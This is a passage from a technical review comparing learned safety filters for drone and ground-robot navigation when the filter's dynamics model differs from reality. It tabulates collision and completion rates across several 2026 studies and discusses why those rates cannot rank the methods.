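When a designer allows for model mismatch, the mismatch may lead to unfinished tasks instead of collisions. *Exposure-Window Online Occupancy Calibration and Learned Backups for Safe Navigation* (Hu, 2026) tests a drone filter at two levels of realism. In the planar version, the drone is a point whose acceleration the filter controls exactly. The realistic version uses a three-dimensional quadrotor, which must tilt before it can accelerate sideways. The filter's model includes this lag, plus an allowance for the remaining difference between predicted and actual motion.

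Hu's filter simulates the proposed action followed by a learned backup manoeuvre, rather than using a safety value function. It accepts the action only if the drone can reach a refuge outside the traffic without entering any place an obstacle could be by then. It also adjusts its assumption about how hard the obstacles can accelerate. Hu compared it with Gatekeeper, an earlier filter that keeps this assumption fixed and uses a hand-designed backup. The obstacles in these tests did not give way to the drone.

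| Filter | Collisions, planar | Completed, planar | Collisions, realistic | Completed, realistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 344 | 76.1% | 137 | 76.2% |
| Gatekeeper | 0 | 78.1% | 0 | 54.7% |
| Hu's filter | 0 | 82.2% | 0 | 75.7% |

The figures for the unfiltered drone are consistent with 1,440 runs in the planar version and 576 in the realistic one. If the filtered drones flew the same number of runs, their collision rate is at most about 0.2% in the planar version and 0.5% in the realistic one, at 95% confidence.

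The lead of Hu's filter over Gatekeeper grew from about 4 percentage points to 21. Hu attributes this to the allowance for prediction errors, which takes up space in narrow corridors and leaves less room for a filter that is already cautious. But the two versions differed in more than the drone's dynamics. The planar tests covered nine scenarios and the realistic ones covered four. Gatekeeper also assumed a maximum obstacle acceleration of 0.5 m/s² in the planar tests and 0.25 m/s² in the realistic ones. With the higher value, it completed no runs in the realistic tests.

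In the realistic tests, the obstacles often broke the filters' assumptions without causing a collision. In 17% of the plans that Hu's filter adopted and 40% of those that Gatekeeper adopted, at least one obstacle later accelerated harder than the plan allowed for. Hu's filter adopted a new plan on more than 95% of steps, at 62 steps per second, so the drone rarely flew the part of a plan where the assumption failed. The obstacles exceeded the assumed limit on only 0.09% of the steps it flew. Frequent replanning can therefore keep a system safe when its formal guarantee no longer holds, and a test without collisions is poor evidence that the assumptions were true. Hu calls the absence of collisions a statistical outcome and not an unconditional guarantee.

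### Real robots

A real robot always differs from its model, usually by an unknown amount. Derajić trained a barrier for a robot with ideal kinematics, then used it on one that skids when it turns and takes time to reach a commanded speed. The robot's estimates of where pedestrians were were also late and noisy. In each of ten trials, one or two people deliberately walked across the robot's path, and it avoided them every time.

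The barrier value briefly dropped slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed, so the robot left the barrier's safe set. Derajić had anticipated this and trained the barrier with the robot and pedestrian radii enlarged by 5 centimetres. The extra distance was enough in these trials, but ten trials are too few to establish a low collision rate. Derajić also did not test any other filter under the same conditions.

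*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of real trials. The policy drives a wheeled robot directly, with no learned value function to check its actions. Training limited the cost in the worst runs instead of the average run. Afterwards, a verifier computed bounds on the actions the policy could output if its observations were slightly wrong. The researchers simulated nine actions within these bounds for one control interval, using an ideal model of the robot, and counted a state as safe if none led to a collision.

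The collision rate was 1.7% in simulation and 8.0% over 500 trials with the real robot, but the share of states that passed the safety check stayed at about 99%. The share did not reflect the increase in collisions for at least two reasons. The check covers only the next control interval, so an irrecoverable state can pass. The share is also calculated over all the states in a run, most of which are far from any collision. Even in the real runs that ended in a collision, 91% of states passed.

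He and colleagues attribute the lower success rate on the real robot to difficulties of physical deployment, such as sensor noise and slow actuators. Of these two, only the slow actuators are a dynamics mismatch. The simulation also used a different robot, a TurtleBot3 instead of a Clearpath Jackal. The increase in the collision rate may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because the simulated rate had a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points across training runs.

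### How the studies compare

| Study | What differed | What the filter assumed | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ConDR* | Pursuer faster and evader slower by a fraction M | The original speeds | 400 starts for each of 3 to 5 networks | Collisions level until M is about ε, then rising |
| Tayal and colleagues | Model error in the filter | The learned model, with a barrier from true transitions | 500 | 1.7% to 3.7% unsafe, 0.5% with the true dynamics |
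| Tayal and colleagues | Model error in the barrier and the filter | The learned model throughout | 500 | 5.4% unsafe |
| Vamsi and colleagues | Friction at 0.85 and 0.70 of the assumed value | Full friction | 16 | 0 and 1 unsafe, 3 and 7 for the planner alone |
| Vamsi and colleagues | Tyre slip and slow actuators | A kinematic car, with a hand-designed barrier | 200 | 70 unsafe at 4 m/s, 12 for the planner alone |
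| Hu | Realistic flight instead of planar | A model with lag and an error allowance | About 576 | No collisions, 75.7% completed |
| Derajić | Real robot instead of an ideal one | Ideal kinematics, with enlarged radii | 10 | No collisions |
| He and colleagues | Real robot instead of a simulated one | No filter | 500 | 8.0% collisions, 1.7% in simulation |

Readers can't use these rates to rank the methods, because no two of the studies share a vehicle, a task and a set of starting states. The same filter with the same mismatch can have almost any collision rate, depending on the task policy. One example is the car whose filter assumes brakes of 5 m/s² when the real ones deliver 4 m/s². At 10 m/s, it crashes whenever the task policy coasts towards the wall from more than 10 metres away. The collision rate is 100% if the policy does that in every run and 5% if it does so in one run out of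 twenty.

Measuring each filter against the unfiltered policy makes the results slightly easier to compare. With the quarter-trained model, Tayal and colleagues' filter prevented about 93% of the failures that occurred without it. At the lowest friction, Vamsi and colleagues' filter prevented six of seven (86%), although one run more or less would change that figure by 14 points. These percentages don't account for how hard the failures were to prevent. A policy that steers at random creates many dangerous situations that a small early correction can resolve, while a competent planner gets into danger mostly where the track leaves little room.

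Most of the changes were also mild, and the researchers knew what they were. The friction test removed at most 30% of the grip, and the largest margin in the aircraft games was 0.10. Both changes lasted for the whole run and affected a single aspect of the dynamics, whereas an old delivery robot might have worn tyres, a heavy load and a slow motor at once. Only the aircraft sweep increased the mismatch until each filter clearly failed, and a designer needs to know how much mismatch causes failure when choosing a margin.

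Of the 510 real runs in the table, only Derajić's ten used a learned barrier. Tests of adaptive filters add a few dozen more runs, and in these, filters that do not adapt did much worse than in the table. In the wind trials of Tonkens and colleagues, the quadcopter hit the wall every time when its filter assumed nominal dynamics. But a test of adaptation needs conditions severe enough to defeat a fixed filter, so these failures, like the successes under mild changes, are weak evidence of how a filter would perform under ordinary wear and weather.
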